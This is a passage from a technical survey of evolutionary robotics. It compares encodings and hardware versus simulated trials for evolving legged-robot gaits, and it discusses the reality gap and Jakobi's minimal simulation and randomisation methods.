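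Glette and colleagues at the University of Oslo avoided that difficulty by building a simulator. They ran 60,000 trials with a simple direct encoding, constrained by hand to produce regular gaits. Lee and colleagues then ran HyperNEAT in the same simulator, with 200 genomes and 200 generations. The speeds below are in centimetres a second. The simulation speeds are averages of the best gaits from 20 runs, and the robot speeds are for the single fastest gaits on a copy of the robot at Cornell University.

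| Encoding | Trials took place | Trials per run | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed gaits, tuned | On the robot | 153 | – | 5.8 |
| HyperNEAT | On the robot | 180 | – | 9.7 |
| Curves through three points | On the robot | 300 | – | 11.1 |
| Simple regular encoding | In simulation | 60,000 | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| HyperNEAT | In simulation | 40,000 | 25.4 | 14.5 |

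HyperNEAT had trailed the simple curves but now ranked first. One possible reason was that a simulator is less noisy than a robot whose motors shut down unpredictably under strain. Lee and colleagues tested this by running HyperNEAT in the simulator with only 180 trials. The best gaits averaged 7.9 centimetres a second, which was not significantly better than on the robot. The lower noise therefore helped little, and most of the improvement probably came from running over 200 times as many trials. Nobody gave the three-point curves 40,000 trials, so the table doesn't show which of the two would do better with that many.

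HyperNEAT was 52% faster than the simple regular encoding in simulation, over 20 runs of each method, but only 5% faster on the robot, at 14.5 centimetres a second against 13.8. That difference of 0.7 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.93 that Lee and colleagues found when they ran the Oslo group's best gait ten times on the Cornell robot. The gait averaged 12.95 centimetres a second there but had reached 17.8 on the Oslo robot, so speed differed more between the two copies of QuadraTot than between the two encodings. Most of HyperNEAT's simulated gaits also transferred badly to the real machine, and Lee and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

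Lee and colleagues had also built in a little more of the walk than before, by slowing the clock signal from 4.2 to 0.64 cycles a second and penalising gaits in which the motors changed direction too often. Both changes were meant to stop the motors from shutting down, and the researchers say the preference for slower rhythms may have improved the gaits as well.

### Letting symmetry evolve

HyperNEAT makes symmetry easy to find but leaves it implicit in a set of functions. ENSO (Evolution of Network Symmetry and mOdularity) makes symmetry an explicit part of the genome. In *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues used it on a four-legged robot with one motor per leg. The legs are slanted and turn continuously like tilted wheels, so walking depends almost entirely on timing.

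Each leg has its own small network, which receives the angles of all four legs and sets the speed of its own leg. At the start, the four networks are identical, and so are all the connections between them, so rearranging the legs in any of the 24 possible ways leaves the wiring diagram unchanged. Occasional mutations break some of this symmetry by splitting one kind of network or connection into two, which can then evolve separately. These mutations are a hundred times rarer than changes to the networks' numerical parameters, so the search mostly improves simple designs before more complicated ones appear.

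One of the best controllers had four identical networks and just two kinds of connection, one between diagonally opposite legs and one for all other pairs. Only eight of the 24 rearrangements of the legs leave this diagram unchanged. The robot trotted, and a trot needs this distinction because diagonal pairs move together while all other pairs are half a cycle apart. Nine of the ten runs ended with different wiring diagrams, some with separate networks for the front and hind legs, but all produced similar trots with roughly the same score.

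On flat ground, a designer could have guessed the right symmetry. In earlier simulations, ENSO was most useful when the symmetry was hard to work out by hand. On a slope, for example, it evolved faster gaits than the same kind of network with a symmetry chosen by the designers.

Valsalam and colleagues also wrote a controller by hand. It followed a fixed timetable for a trot and sped up or slowed down each leg to correct its error. It trotted much like the evolved controller when the robot was undisturbed, but did worse in two tests. When the experimenters lowered the motors' top speed by 10%, as a weak battery might, the legs of the hand-written controller could no longer keep up with the timetable and lost their coordination. The evolved controller slowed its whole gait and stayed coordinated even with a reduction of 60%. In the second test, one hind leg started half a cycle out of phase.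 The evolved controller corrected this in about two seconds, while the hand-written one took more than 30. Valsalam and Miikkulainen report in *Evolving Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots* that the robot walked in a zigzag during that time.

Part of the difference comes from the designers, who chose whether each leg could respond to the others. In the evolved controller, every leg's network receives the angles of the other legs, so a delay in one can slow them all, whereas each leg in the hand-written controller follows the timetable regardless of the rest. A hand-written controller that slowed its timetable whenever a leg fell behind would have been a fairer comparison, though Valsalam and colleagues argue that it is difficult to do this and still walk as fast as possible.

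The loss of a leg was harder to handle. With one hind leg disabled, both the controller evolved on four legs and the hand-written one made the robot curve to one side. The robot walked straight only after the experimenters evolved a new controller with that leg disabled in the simulation. Surprisingly, the new controller still had four identical networks, including one that sent useless commands to the disabled leg. ENSO's advantage here was that it could redesign the walk automatically.

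### Narrowing the search one rule at a time

These experiments suggest that a narrow encoding lets evolution find a walk quickly but rules out most other movements, while a broad one allows more movements but needs more trials. This is hard to test by comparing results from different laboratories, because their robots, scores and algorithms differ. In *A Biologically Inspired Approach to Feasible Gait Learning for a Hexapod Robot*, Belter and Skrzypczyński (2010) kept the simulated robot, the evolutionary algorithm and the score the same and changed only what the genome could describe.

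The robot, Ragno, has six legs with three motors each. Each trial lasted 1.6 seconds, with a new command every tenth of a second, and the score was the robot's average forward speed. In the first simulation, the genome listed a separate angle for every motor at every command. In the later ones, each leg could take only six positions, three on the ground and three in the air or lifting off. The experimenters then added rules from studies of insects.

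| Simulation | What the designers supplied | Numbers in the genome (at most) | Best gait | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the range of each joint | 288 | Chaotic small jumps | 0.125 |
| 2 | Six positions for each leg | 96 | Irregular, falls over | 0.073 |
| 3 | Six positions, a repeating cycle | 97 | Regular, mostly small jumps | 0.080 |
| 4 | As 3, with opposite legs half a cycle apart | 49 | Tripod, not quite straight | 0.093 |
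| 5 | As 3, with neighbours on the right side half a cycle apart | 65 | Nearly a tripod | 0.086 |
| 6 | Six positions and both timing rules, no set cycle | 16 | Smooth tripod | 0.098 |

The first row shows the risk of judging an encoding by its score. The broadest genome produced the highest speed, but its jumping was too chaotic for the real robot and could have overstressed the motors. This was an exploit, because the aim was a gait the robot could use, and the score measured distance without accounting for the movement's effect on the robot.

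The clearest evidence for the trade-off is the difference between simulations 2 and 6. Simulation 2 allows the same six positions as simulation 6 but has no timing rules, so its genome can describe every gait that simulation 6 can. A gait of at least 0.098 metres a second was therefore possible in simulation 2, but the search reached only 0.073. Simulation 2 did worse because its encoding allows about 5 × 10⁷⁴ genomes, compared with about 3 × 10¹² in simulation 6. The learning curves, averaged over ten runs, also rose much faster in the last three simulations.

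However, evolution was responsible for less and less of the walk. Together, the two timing rules force the legs into two alternating tripods, so evolution did not discover the tripod in simulation 6. It evolved the movement of one leg, including its regular repetition, which no rule required. Simulations 4 and 5 are more informative about what can emerge, because each imposed only one of the timing rules. When Belter and Skrzypczyński imposed a half-cycle offset between opposite legs, evolution came close to the same offset between neighbouring legs. When they imposed it between neighbours on the right side, opposite legs ended up half a cycle apart.

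The narrow encoding did produce a faster walk than its designers had. After they adjusted the simulator to match the robot more closely, simulation 6 produced a tripod gait that moved the real Ragno forward at 0.137 metres a second, compared with 0.09 for their hand-programmed tripod gait. The hand-programmed gait included moments when all six feet were on the ground, which kept the body level but slowed the robot down, and the evolved gait left them out. But the same encoding could never produce a wave gait, or a limp to compensate for a damaged leg, because five of the legs can only copy the first one or do the opposite.

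Lee and colleagues' results complicate the trade-off, because HyperNEAT could produce irregular gaits and still beat an encoding that people had restricted to regular ones. HyperNEAT makes regular patterns easy to reach without ruling out the rest, so an encoding can guide the search by making some gaits more likely, as well as by excluding others. That guidance was of little use in a search of only 180 trials, where a few well-chosen curves were at least as good.

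Gait speed is also not enough to judge an encoding by if the robot will have to adapt later. *Comparing the evolvability of generative encoding schemes* examines how well mutants of evolved hexapod controllers perform and how much they vary. It compares a direct encoding with two generative ones, one of them similar to HyperNEAT. Both generative encodings produced fast gaits, but they differed in how much useful variation their mutations created.

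## Scoring gaits on the robot itself

The searches on the physical QuadraTot were short because each hardware trial takes as long as the walk plus the time to bring the robot back to its start. The same gait also scores differently from one trial to the next because the feet land and slip differently. Wear also affects the scores, since a controller tested late in a run may be tested on a weaker robot than an earlier one.

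Experimenters put up with this because a simulator can be wrong about the robot. Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005), in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, point out that it may not reproduce motors or soft parts faithfully enough. In the late 1990s, they experimented on two of Sony's robot dogs: a prototype called OPEN-R and the ERS-110, Sony's first commercial AIBO. They wanted dynamic gaits, which Sony's engineers had largely failed to produce by hand.

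### One trial

The robot ran in a walled pen with a strip of coloured cloth at the centre of each end. A cable supplied power and carried data out, but the evolutionary algorithm ran on the robot's own processor and used its sensors. In early versions, a person scored each gait, as with Rodney.

At the start of a trial, the robot turned until its camera had kept the strip near the middle of the picture for two seconds. A distance sensor in the head then took seven readings, which the software averaged. The sensor was reliable only between 10 and 80 centimetres, so a robot that stood farther away first approached with a hand-programmed crawl. The software then switched to the gait under test, and the robot ran towards the strip for seven seconds or until it came within 20 centimetres of a wall. Finally it turned its head to find the strip again and measured the remaining distance and the angle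 θ between the strip and its own forward direction. The score was

score = (starting distance − final distance) / time × straightness

The straightness term starts from 1 − |θ|/90°, which is 1 for a robot that faces the strip and 0 for one that faces sideways. The same sideways error produces a larger angle at close range, so the software reduced the penalty when the robot finished near the strip. A robot that fell, lost sight of the strip or finished facing 90 degrees or more away from it scored zero. After a fall, the robot got up by itself, using another hand-programmed movement, and went on to the next gait.

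Because the sensor only worked up to 80 centimetres, the fastest gaits had very short trials. A run from 80 centimetres to 20 covers 60 centimetres, which takes 3.6 seconds at 10 metres a minute. An error of 3 centimetres in that distance changes the measured speed by half a metre a minute.

### Lucky parents

Hornby and colleagues found that a single trial was a poor measure of a gait, so they gave each gait three trials and averaged the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the spread of the error in the score by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, but testing takes three times as long.

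Averaging does not solve the problem completely, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep gaits whose trials happened to go well. Suppose 30 gaits all have a true speed of 8 metres a minute, and single trials vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 metre a minute. The highest of 30 single scores will be about 10 on average, and the highest of 30 three-trial averages will be about 9.2, even though no gait is faster than the others.

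This kind of error could do lasting damage in Sony's experiments because they used a steady-state algorithm, which replaces one member of the population at a time instead of a whole generation. The population had 30 genomes. Half the time, on average, the program picked two, copied the better one with small changes to between one and eight of its numbers, and put the copy in place of the worse one. Otherwise it picked three, and a child of the two better ones replaced the third. For each number in the genome, the child's value was

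c = p₁ + α × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the parents' values and α is a random number between −1 and 1. If the parents' step lengths are 60 and 50 millimetres, the child's can be anything from 50 to 70. Unlike crossover by cutting and swapping, this can produce values outside the parents' range.

The genome with the highest score never loses such a comparison, so a bad gait that once received a very high score by mistake would stay in the population and keep producing children. Hornby and colleagues saw inaccurate distance readings pull the search towards poor gaits in this way. They therefore counted how often each genome served as a parent. On the fourth occasion, the robot tested the gait again, and the new score replaced the old one. This limits the extra trials to genomes that reproduce repeatedly, because a lucky score does little harm in a genome that has no children.

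### A faster pace, until the starting angle decided the score

Before they tried evolution, Sony's engineers had programmed a crawl that moved the prototype at 5 metres a minute and a faster crawl, halfway to a trot, that reached 6. Their pace gait sometimes moved the robot backwards, and they failed to produce a trot.

The software that moved the legs had 61 adjustable numbers. For the prototype, Hornby and colleagues fixed some of these and made others the same for all legs, which left 20 for evolution to set. Those 20 covered the robot's posture, the path and speed of its feet, the sway of its body and the stiffness of its motors. The experimenters chose the order in which the legs moved themselves, picking a pace or a trot before each run.

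Hornby and colleagues also replaced every random gait in the first generation that made the robot fall. None of the first 30 random trots did, but they had to try 84 random paces to find 30 that kept the robot upright. The pace still became the faster gait. After 330 evaluations, or about 11 hours at two minutes each, the best paces reached 10.2 metres a minute, roughly 40 body lengths. The best trot reached 6.5 metres a minute and was not fully dynamic, because a third leg dragged along the ground. They suspect that a robot without a flexible torso has trouble lifting two diagonally opposite legs high enough. They plot only one run for each gait, so the difference in speed could be partly chance, but it fits the dragging they saw.

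The pace then stopped improving. The robot often turned slightly during the second it took the software to switch to the new gait, so even a gait that ran perfectly straight could receive a poor straightness score. A small turn at the start can leave the robot facing well away from the strip at the end. If the robot starts 80 centimetres from the strip, points 10 degrees to one side of it and runs 60 centimetres straight ahead, it ends up facing about 36 degrees away from the strip. The allowance for short distances reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

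Early in the run, the starting angle hardly mattered because some gaits were several times as fast as others. Once the best gaits were nearly equal, it mostly decided which scored highest. Selection could not build on a lucky starting angle, because a genome doesn't pass it on to its children. So the plateau at 10 metres a minute is not evidence that the robot could go no faster. Measuring the robot's direction again after the switch would probably have let the search continue.

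### Rods on the carpet

The evolved gaits often performed quite differently on another floor, or on another robot of the same model. A company can't sell a gait that works only on the laboratory carpet, so Hornby and colleagues made the trials harder to try to evolve more robust gaits. They laid six plastic rods across the ERS-110's path, positioned so that its front and rear legs had to cross at least two of them in a typical trial. When there were too many rods, the robot kept stepping on them and turning off course, which lowered the scores of good gaits, while too few had no effect on the search.

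Hornby and colleagues made three runs on the carpet with rods and three on the plain carpet. Each run had 500 evaluations and took about 25 hours. Most early gaits dragged their feet. This did little harm on the plain carpet, but with the rods a dragging foot caught and the robot fell, scoring zero. By the end of these runs, the gaits lifted the feet high enough to clear the rods. They then tested the best gait from each kind of carpet on four surfaces, using three robots. The gait evolved with rods was faster on all four.

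The mechanism is plausible, and because the test used three robots, it is unlikely that one unusual machine produced the result. But the test compared only one gait from each condition, and a single gait can be better for reasons unrelated to rods. Testing the best gait from each of the six runs would have been more convincing.

The gait that Sony sold came from a further run on the rough surface, in which the experimenters filled the first generation with slightly altered copies of one good gait. The run produced a trot of 9 metres a minute, much faster than any gait from the first six runs. Sony's quality assurance department approved it for the consumer AIBO, the ERS-110, and Hornby and colleagues report that more than 10,000 of these robots were sold. A commercial test is unusually strong evidence for an evolved gait, because the people who judged this one had not designed the experiment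 and needed the gait to work in customers' homes.

### Nine legs and compressed air

Zykov and colleagues saw the AIBO experiments as the only earlier case of dynamic gaits evolved on a legged robot, but objected that the type of gait was fixed in advance and evolution only refined it. This is true of the prototype, but the ERS-110's genome included two numbers for leg timing. One was the delay between the fore and hind legs, which is 0.5 for a trot and 0.75 for a crawl. According to Hornby and colleagues, the search started with values between these two, and the best gait had a delay of 0.67. The gait type therefore did evolve, though the starting values were well away from a pace, which has a delay of 0.

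Zykov and colleagues built in only a rhythm because a designer would have had little else to base a gait on. Their robot's nine legs are fixed to three rigid sections, which are joined by 12 pistons that run on compressed air. No piston moves just one leg, because extending one tilts a whole section and shifts several feet at once. The robot weighs 9 kilograms and can rest on any of its five sides.

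Two valves drive each piston, and each valve is either on or off. The genome has three numbers for each of the 24 valves: its starting state, how long it stays in the next state and how long in the one after that. The last two always add up to the same total, so all the valves repeat with the same period, between 0.25 and 2.5 seconds. Each valve also switches exactly twice per cycle, so no gait can use two short bursts from the same valve within one cycle.

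Each trial lasted five seconds. A camera above the cage photographed a red ball on the robot's upper front foot before and after the trial, and the score was the distance between the ball's two positions. The population had 30 genomes, and the algorithm left the best five unchanged. The first run took 750 trials and two and a half hours, and the second took 490 trials and two hours. The fastest gait moved at 28 centimetres a second. In this gait the robot leans its front and rear sections forward, throws them ahead while most of its weight rests on the two middle feet, and then pulls the middle section after them.

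It is less clear whether these gaits were dynamic than how fast they were. In 50 simulated runs, fast gaits tended to spend more of their time statically unstable than slow ones. On the real robot, measurements from foot sensors showed the best gaits to be unstable for only 0.2% to 5.5% of the time, and the fastest for 1.3%. These figures are probably too low, because the sensors could register contact when a foot was up to 6 millimetres above the floor, and they counted dragging feet as support. Read conservatively, the hardware results show that the robot had brief dynamic phases, but not that faster gaits were more dynamic.

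The two runs also ended with quite different gaits. Zykov and colleagues conclude that more runs would turn up others, which is reasonable after only two, so nobody knows how close 28 centimetres a second is to the robot's limit.

### A robot that changes the length of its legs

Hardware trials at the University of Oslo varied the robot's body as well as its gait. DyRET is a four-legged robot with motors that lengthen or shorten its upper and lower leg segments at about a millimetre a second, which is too slow to use during a step but fast enough to change the robot's build between trials. The robot was designed to survive falls from unstable gaits, according to *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* (2019).

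Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved a robot's leg lengths and crawling gait together. They did this first at 14.8 volts, the best voltage for the motors, and then at 12 volts, which reduces the motors' speed and force by about 20%. They scored speed and stability separately. Selecting for speed alone favours gaits on the verge of falling, while selecting for stability alone favours standing still. Their algorithm kept a set of gaits that no other gait beat on both scores.

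The experimenters reduced noise within each trial. The robot walked one and a half metres forward and then returned with the same gait in reverse, and the score was the average for the two directions. This partly cancels the effect of small differences between the left and right legs, and it brings the robot back to its start. When the experimenters repeated five of the gaits ten times each on another day, the average speeds were close to the original scores. The fastest gait, which had scored 8.78 metres a minute, averaged 8.96, with a standard deviation of 0.13. One careful trial per gait was evidently enough here, though it required a camera-based motion-capture system, which the AIBO experiments did not use.

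At the lower voltage, that gait slowed to 5.59 metres a minute, a loss of 38%, while the slowest of the five hardly changed. Evolution at 12 volts found gaits as good as the earlier ones at low and moderate speeds, but none much faster than 6 metres a minute. The legs were also shorter, using 35% of their adjustable length on average instead of 50%. Short legs act like a low gear, trading speed for force. Each run tested only 64 combinations, and Nygaard and colleagues left measuring how much better evolution does than random search to later work. Each run took about an hour, according to *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020).

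A second experiment changed the floor instead of the voltage. In *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020), Nygaard, Martin and colleagues made five runs on a hard carpet and five on a soft one. They alternated between the two so that wear would affect both equally, and let the robot cool whenever a motor exceeded 60°C. The first and last runs on each carpet both contributed gaits to the best overall set, which suggests that the robot had not deteriorated badly.

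Only gaits on the hard carpet exceeded 15 metres a minute. The best robots there had lower leg lengths spread across the whole adjustable range, while all but one of the best on the soft carpet stayed below 40% of it. Nygaard and colleagues then tested 12 of these robots 20 times on each of four carpets, two of them new. The robots performed most similarly on carpets of similar hardness, even when the textures differed. This fits the AIBO result that a gait is partly specialised to the floor it evolved on, and suggests that the floor's hardness matters more than its texture.

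A person still had to carry the robot back after each of these trials, and could repeat or discard a trial if something went wrong, such as the operator tripping. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the human judgement that AIBO's automatic scoring had removed. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) describes a different learning method that avoids carrying the robot back. Its six-legged robot chose each movement based on where the last one had left it, but it needed exact information about its position and surroundings.

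Much of the time spent on each controller goes to steps other than the walk itself. For the ERS-110 and the pneumatic robot, the time per controller is the length of the runs divided by the number of controllers tested.

| Experiment | Controllers tested per run | Time for each | Walking time for each, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO prototype, pace | 330 | 2 minutes | 21 seconds |
| AIBO ERS-110 | 500 | 3 minutes | 21 seconds |
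| Pneumatic robot | 490 and 750 | 13 seconds | 5 seconds |
| DyRET, two voltages | 64 | Up to 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| DyRET, two carpets | 256 | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

AIBO spent less than a fifth of its time performing the gaits under test, so faster positioning and measurement could have saved far more time than shorter runs.

### Hardware trials in 2025 and 2026

Physical trials are still attractive where a robot is hard to model. *Survival of the fastest* (2025) reports experiments on small swimming robots powered by a scanning laser beam. The experiments used particle swarm optimisation, a relative of the genetic algorithm in which candidates move towards the best settings found so far instead of breeding. The fastest robot swam 10 centimetres a minute, or 0.09 body lengths a second. The trials also produced a slower way of moving, in which a small part of the body oscillates in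 time with the beam. With this motion, the robot follows the light closely, which could make it easier to steer.

Some recent work on legged robots uses the hardware only at the end. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes searching in simulation for new gaits after damage, then testing the best gait for each kind of damage on the real robot. The robot travelled slightly less well than the simulation predicted and veered off course more. *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026) also reports a search in simulation followed by physical tests of a few selected gaits.

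Parker, Asaro and O'Connor (2026), in *Decentralized Evolution of Hexapod Gaits with Independent Leg Controllers*, have not yet used a physical robot. Each leg of their simulated hexapod evolved in its own population, as in Parker's earlier work with Angliss. They tested 50 gaits per generation, for 20 seconds each, and a run lasted 3,000 generations. On a real robot, one run would take 35 days of continuous walking, with no time for resets or repairs. They made ten runs for each condition.

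## Evolving in simulation and moving the result to a real robot

A simulator is useful when a run would take 35 days on a real hexapod. Simulated motors don't overheat or wear out, nobody has to carry the robot back to its start, and a simple simulator runs much faster than real time. In *Leveraging Evolutionary Algorithms for Feasible Hexapod Locomotion Across Uneven Terrain* (2021), Vice, Sukthankar and Douglas tested 200 gaits in each of 23 generations on a simulated obstacle course, for up to 90 seconds per gait. On hardware, that run could have taken 115 hours.

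The main drawback of evolving in simulation is the reality gap, the loss of performance when the controller runs on a real robot. Every simulator has some inaccuracies, and selection makes them matter more than they would in ordinary engineering. Suppose a simulator makes feet slide too easily, so that one odd shuffle reaches 20 centimetres a second in simulation but only 4 on the robot, while sound gaits reach 10 in both. A designer who tried five gaits would probably miss the shuffle, but a search that tries thousands and keeps the fastest is likely to find it, and will then breed from it.

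A simulator's error is a worse problem than the lucky scores in the AIBO trials. Retesting a gait exposed a lucky score, but a simulator repeats the same error every time. The shuffle scores 20 on each retest, and so do its children, so selection can, throughout the run, keep refining gaits that exploit the error.

### Too little noise, and too much

Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are hard to simulate. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They measured its motors and sensors, fitted a simulator to the measurements, and evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.

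Real sensor readings vary at random, so the researchers ran the simulator with no noise, with about as much as they had measured, and with twice as much. They made five runs for each task at each noise level, then scored each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and how closely the real robot matched that behaviour. The table gives the average scores.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Lamp: behaviour | Lamp: match |
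|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and five runs are few, but the causes of two failures are clear. One controller evolved without noise drove round the simulated room in an endless circuit, turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real Khepera never turned through quite the same angle twice, so it drifted out of the circuit and then hit obstacles because its network couldn't detect them on one side.

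The other failure came from doubling the noise in the simulator. When this robot faced the lamp, the light only just reached the two sensors that steered it, and the network treated both readings as zero. The evolved controller relied on the simulator's extra noise, which pushed both readings over the threshold often enough to drive the robot forward. The real sensors had too little noise for that, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

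*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* recommends matching the simulated noise to the real level, or using too much rather than too little. The Khepera marks support matching the noise, but they are little evidence for using too much, since doubled noise did slightly better than no noise on one task and slightly worse on the other. Matching real uncertainty can also work for legged robots. The simulator behind ENSO's trotting quadruped allowed for errors in the sensors and motors, and Valsalam and Miikkulainen report that the real robot reproduced the trot on linoleum and carpet.

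A cruder remedy is to continue evolution on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe Khepera controllers, evolved in simulation by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, that transferred badly but recovered after a few more generations on the robot. This requires hardware trials, but far fewer than a search that starts from random genomes.

### Networks that wait for the leg

In 1996, Gallagher, Beer and colleagues moved walking networks from a simulated insect to a real six-legged robot. According to the survey *Evolutionary robotics*, each leg had five neurons and an angle sensor, as in Beer and Gallagher's 1992 simulations. One neuron pushed the leg forward, one pushed it back, and one raised or lowered the foot. The other two had no assigned role. The genome held 50 numbers. If the leg network was otherwise the same as in 1992, 40 of them specified that network and the other ten specified the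 connections between legs.

The sensor probably helped the networks work on the real robot. Suppose a real leg swings 20% more slowly than the simulated one. An open-loop list of timed commands would lift the foot before the leg had finished pushing. A neuron that switches when the leg reaches a certain angle would switch later, so the step would take longer but keep its shape. Jakobi (1997) argues more generally, in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, that behaviour which keeps correcting itself tolerates more error in the simulator than behaviour which runs without feedback.

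But sensors alone don't guarantee this, since the Khepera that needed extra noise also had them. The trials also have to be designed so that fragile controllers score poorly.

### Randomising what the controller should ignore

Jakobi proposed giving up on building an accurate simulator. He divided a simulator's contents into the "base set", which holds the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, and the "implementation aspects", which are there only because the program won't run without them.

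The simulation varies the implementation aspects so widely from trial to trial that no controller can profit from them. It varies the base set only slightly, by about as much as the designer suspects the model is wrong. A controller's score is its average over several trials. One that relies on a quirk of the simulator does well in some trials and badly in others, so it scores lower than one that doesn't rely on it.

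The simulation has to vary from one trial to the next. Controllers can come to rely on noise that is present in every trial, as the jittering Khepera showed. They can also tune themselves to a floor whose friction fluctuates around one fixed value. If the simulation picks a new friction value for each trial and keeps it constant until the end, a gait has to work on both slippery and sticky floors.

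Jakobi tried this on a memory task in which a Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and at a T-junction has to turn towards the side where the lamp was. His simulator replaced the T-junction with two plain corridors. After the simulated robot drove down the first, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others and randomly in the rest.

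Other details changed with every trial. The corridors were between 13 and 23 centimetres wide, the robot started up to 22.5 degrees off course, and each wheel ran up to a centimetre a second too fast or too slow. The simulator took only about 300 lines of code and ran the equivalent of 17 months of driving in about four hours.

Jakobi then ran one of the evolved networks on the real robot 60 times, in corridors of three widths, and it turned the right way every time. One of the corridors was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator. These trials are strong evidence that this network works on the real robot, but they don't show how many of the others would have done as well.

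A second experiment suggests that a rough simulation can work better than evolution on hardware. The Sussex group used its gantry robot to evolve controllers that find a white triangle. After about 36 hours of real trials, the controllers were roughly 80% reliable. They failed if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely under lamps flashing at different rates.

Jakobi's simulator for these flashing lights specified very little about what the robot would see. A point on the dark wall gave a brightness from 0 to 13, a point on a white shape gave 14 or 15, and a point on the floor or ceiling could give any value. He reports that controllers evolved this way were extremely robust on the real gantry. The controllers evolved on hardware had run only under the laboratory's usual lighting, much as AIBO's early gaits had run on only one carpet, whereas a simulator can change the lighting for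 every trial without extra work.

Jakobi acknowledges two weaknesses in the method. The designer has to notice every accidental feature of the simulator, and some are subtle. If the simulation varies too much, no controller scores reliably and nothing useful evolves.

### An eight-legged robot in a very simple world

Walking seems poorly suited to such a rough simulator. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi worked with an eight-legged robot about 30 centimetres long, with two motors per leg. When the sixteen motors work against each other, the robot's movements are nearly unpredictable. Legs collide, the belly drags, and half the feet may push forward while the others push back.

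His way out was to notice that none of this happens when the robot walks well. The simulator had to be right only about good walking, and it could be wrong about everything else as long as bad walking scored badly. It computed the speed of each side of the robot as

speed = Σᵢ (lᵢ × vᵢ)

where vᵢ is how fast leg i moves backward relative to the body, negative if it moves forward, and lᵢ is how low the leg is, from 0 when fully raised to 1 when fully lowered. In Jakobi's example, two legs on one side push back at 0.1 with l = 0.8, while the other two swing forward at 0.1 with l = 0.2. The side moves at 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

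This is physically wrong, because a leg in the air can't slow the robot down, but it guides selection very well. If all four legs are equally low, the pushes cancel and the speed is zero. Every small lift of a leg on its way forward raises the score, up to 0.2 when those legs are fully raised and the others fully lowered. The raised legs then contribute nothing, as on a real robot, so the simulator's errors lead evolution towards gaits that it models correctly. Small penalties for an unstable stance and a dragging belly also guided selection.

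Each controller faced four situations in random order, for five seconds each. It had to walk forward when nothing was nearby, turn away on the spot when an object was on one side, and back off after a bump. The network used the same six-neuron circuit for each of the eight legs, and signals from the sensors could switch off individual connections, which changed the walk. The genome consisted of 177 numbers.

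Reliable controllers appeared in practically every run within about 3,500 generations. That took 14 hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 11 weeks on the robot. (The 14 hours is Jakobi's own figure; the survey *Evolutionary robotics* gives two.) Each leg moved half a cycle out of phase with the leg opposite, in an eight-legged version of the tripod gait. To turn, the robot reversed the motion of the legs on one side.

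Jakobi reports that the real robot walked, turned and backed away as it should, but he had no measurements to prove it because the legs had no position sensors. His standard was also generous, since he accepted a walk that was jerkier or quicker than the simulated one. The result looks even easier to achieve because controllers evolved with an early bug, which applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, still worked on the real robot. A robot with eight legs can probably walk despite many flaws in its controller.

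Jakobi's octopod experiment, a famous case of minimal simulation, did not use randomisation because he found the model close enough without it. It therefore tested only his idea of modelling nothing beyond successful behaviour. That idea depends on good walking being simpler to model than bad walking, which he says won't be true for many robots. A running robot slips, bounces and lands hard even when it runs well, so its simulator has to include those things.

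### Keeping to movements the simulator gets right

Designers can also stop evolution from producing movements that the simulator handles badly. Lipson and Pollack, in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), evolved bodies and controllers together from bars, motors and artificial neurons, and selected the machines that moved best. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* explains that their simulator treated motion as quasi-static, searching at each step for the position with the least energy and ignoring momentum. Machines could therefore score by crawling but not by leaping or coasting.

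According to the science news site Hayadan, the fastest designs emerged after 300 to 600 generations. A 3D printer then built them, and people added the motors. Printing removes one source of error, because the real bars have almost exactly the shape of the simulated ones. It doesn't correct differences between simulated and real friction, and some of the printed machines slipped and covered much less ground than their simulated versions.

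Vice and colleagues restricted the movement of each joint for a similar reason. They allowed only simple waves, because a more complicated pattern might demand speeds that the real hexapod's motors couldn't reach. They also worried that the robot's processor would update the commands less often than the computer running the simulation. These precautions are sensible, but Vice and colleagues tested the resulting gait only in simulation. A restriction also protects only against the errors its designer anticipated, and a simulator can have others. For example, they describe hexapod gaits by Manglik, Gupta and Bhanot (2016) that lost efficiency on a real robot because the simulator had no friction.

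### Domain randomisation

Jakobi's randomisation is now a standard part of robot learning, where it is called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularised the term in 2017. They trained a vision system on simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting, so that a real photograph would look like one more variation. In Jakobi's terms, the randomised features were implementation aspects, which the system had to learn to ignore.

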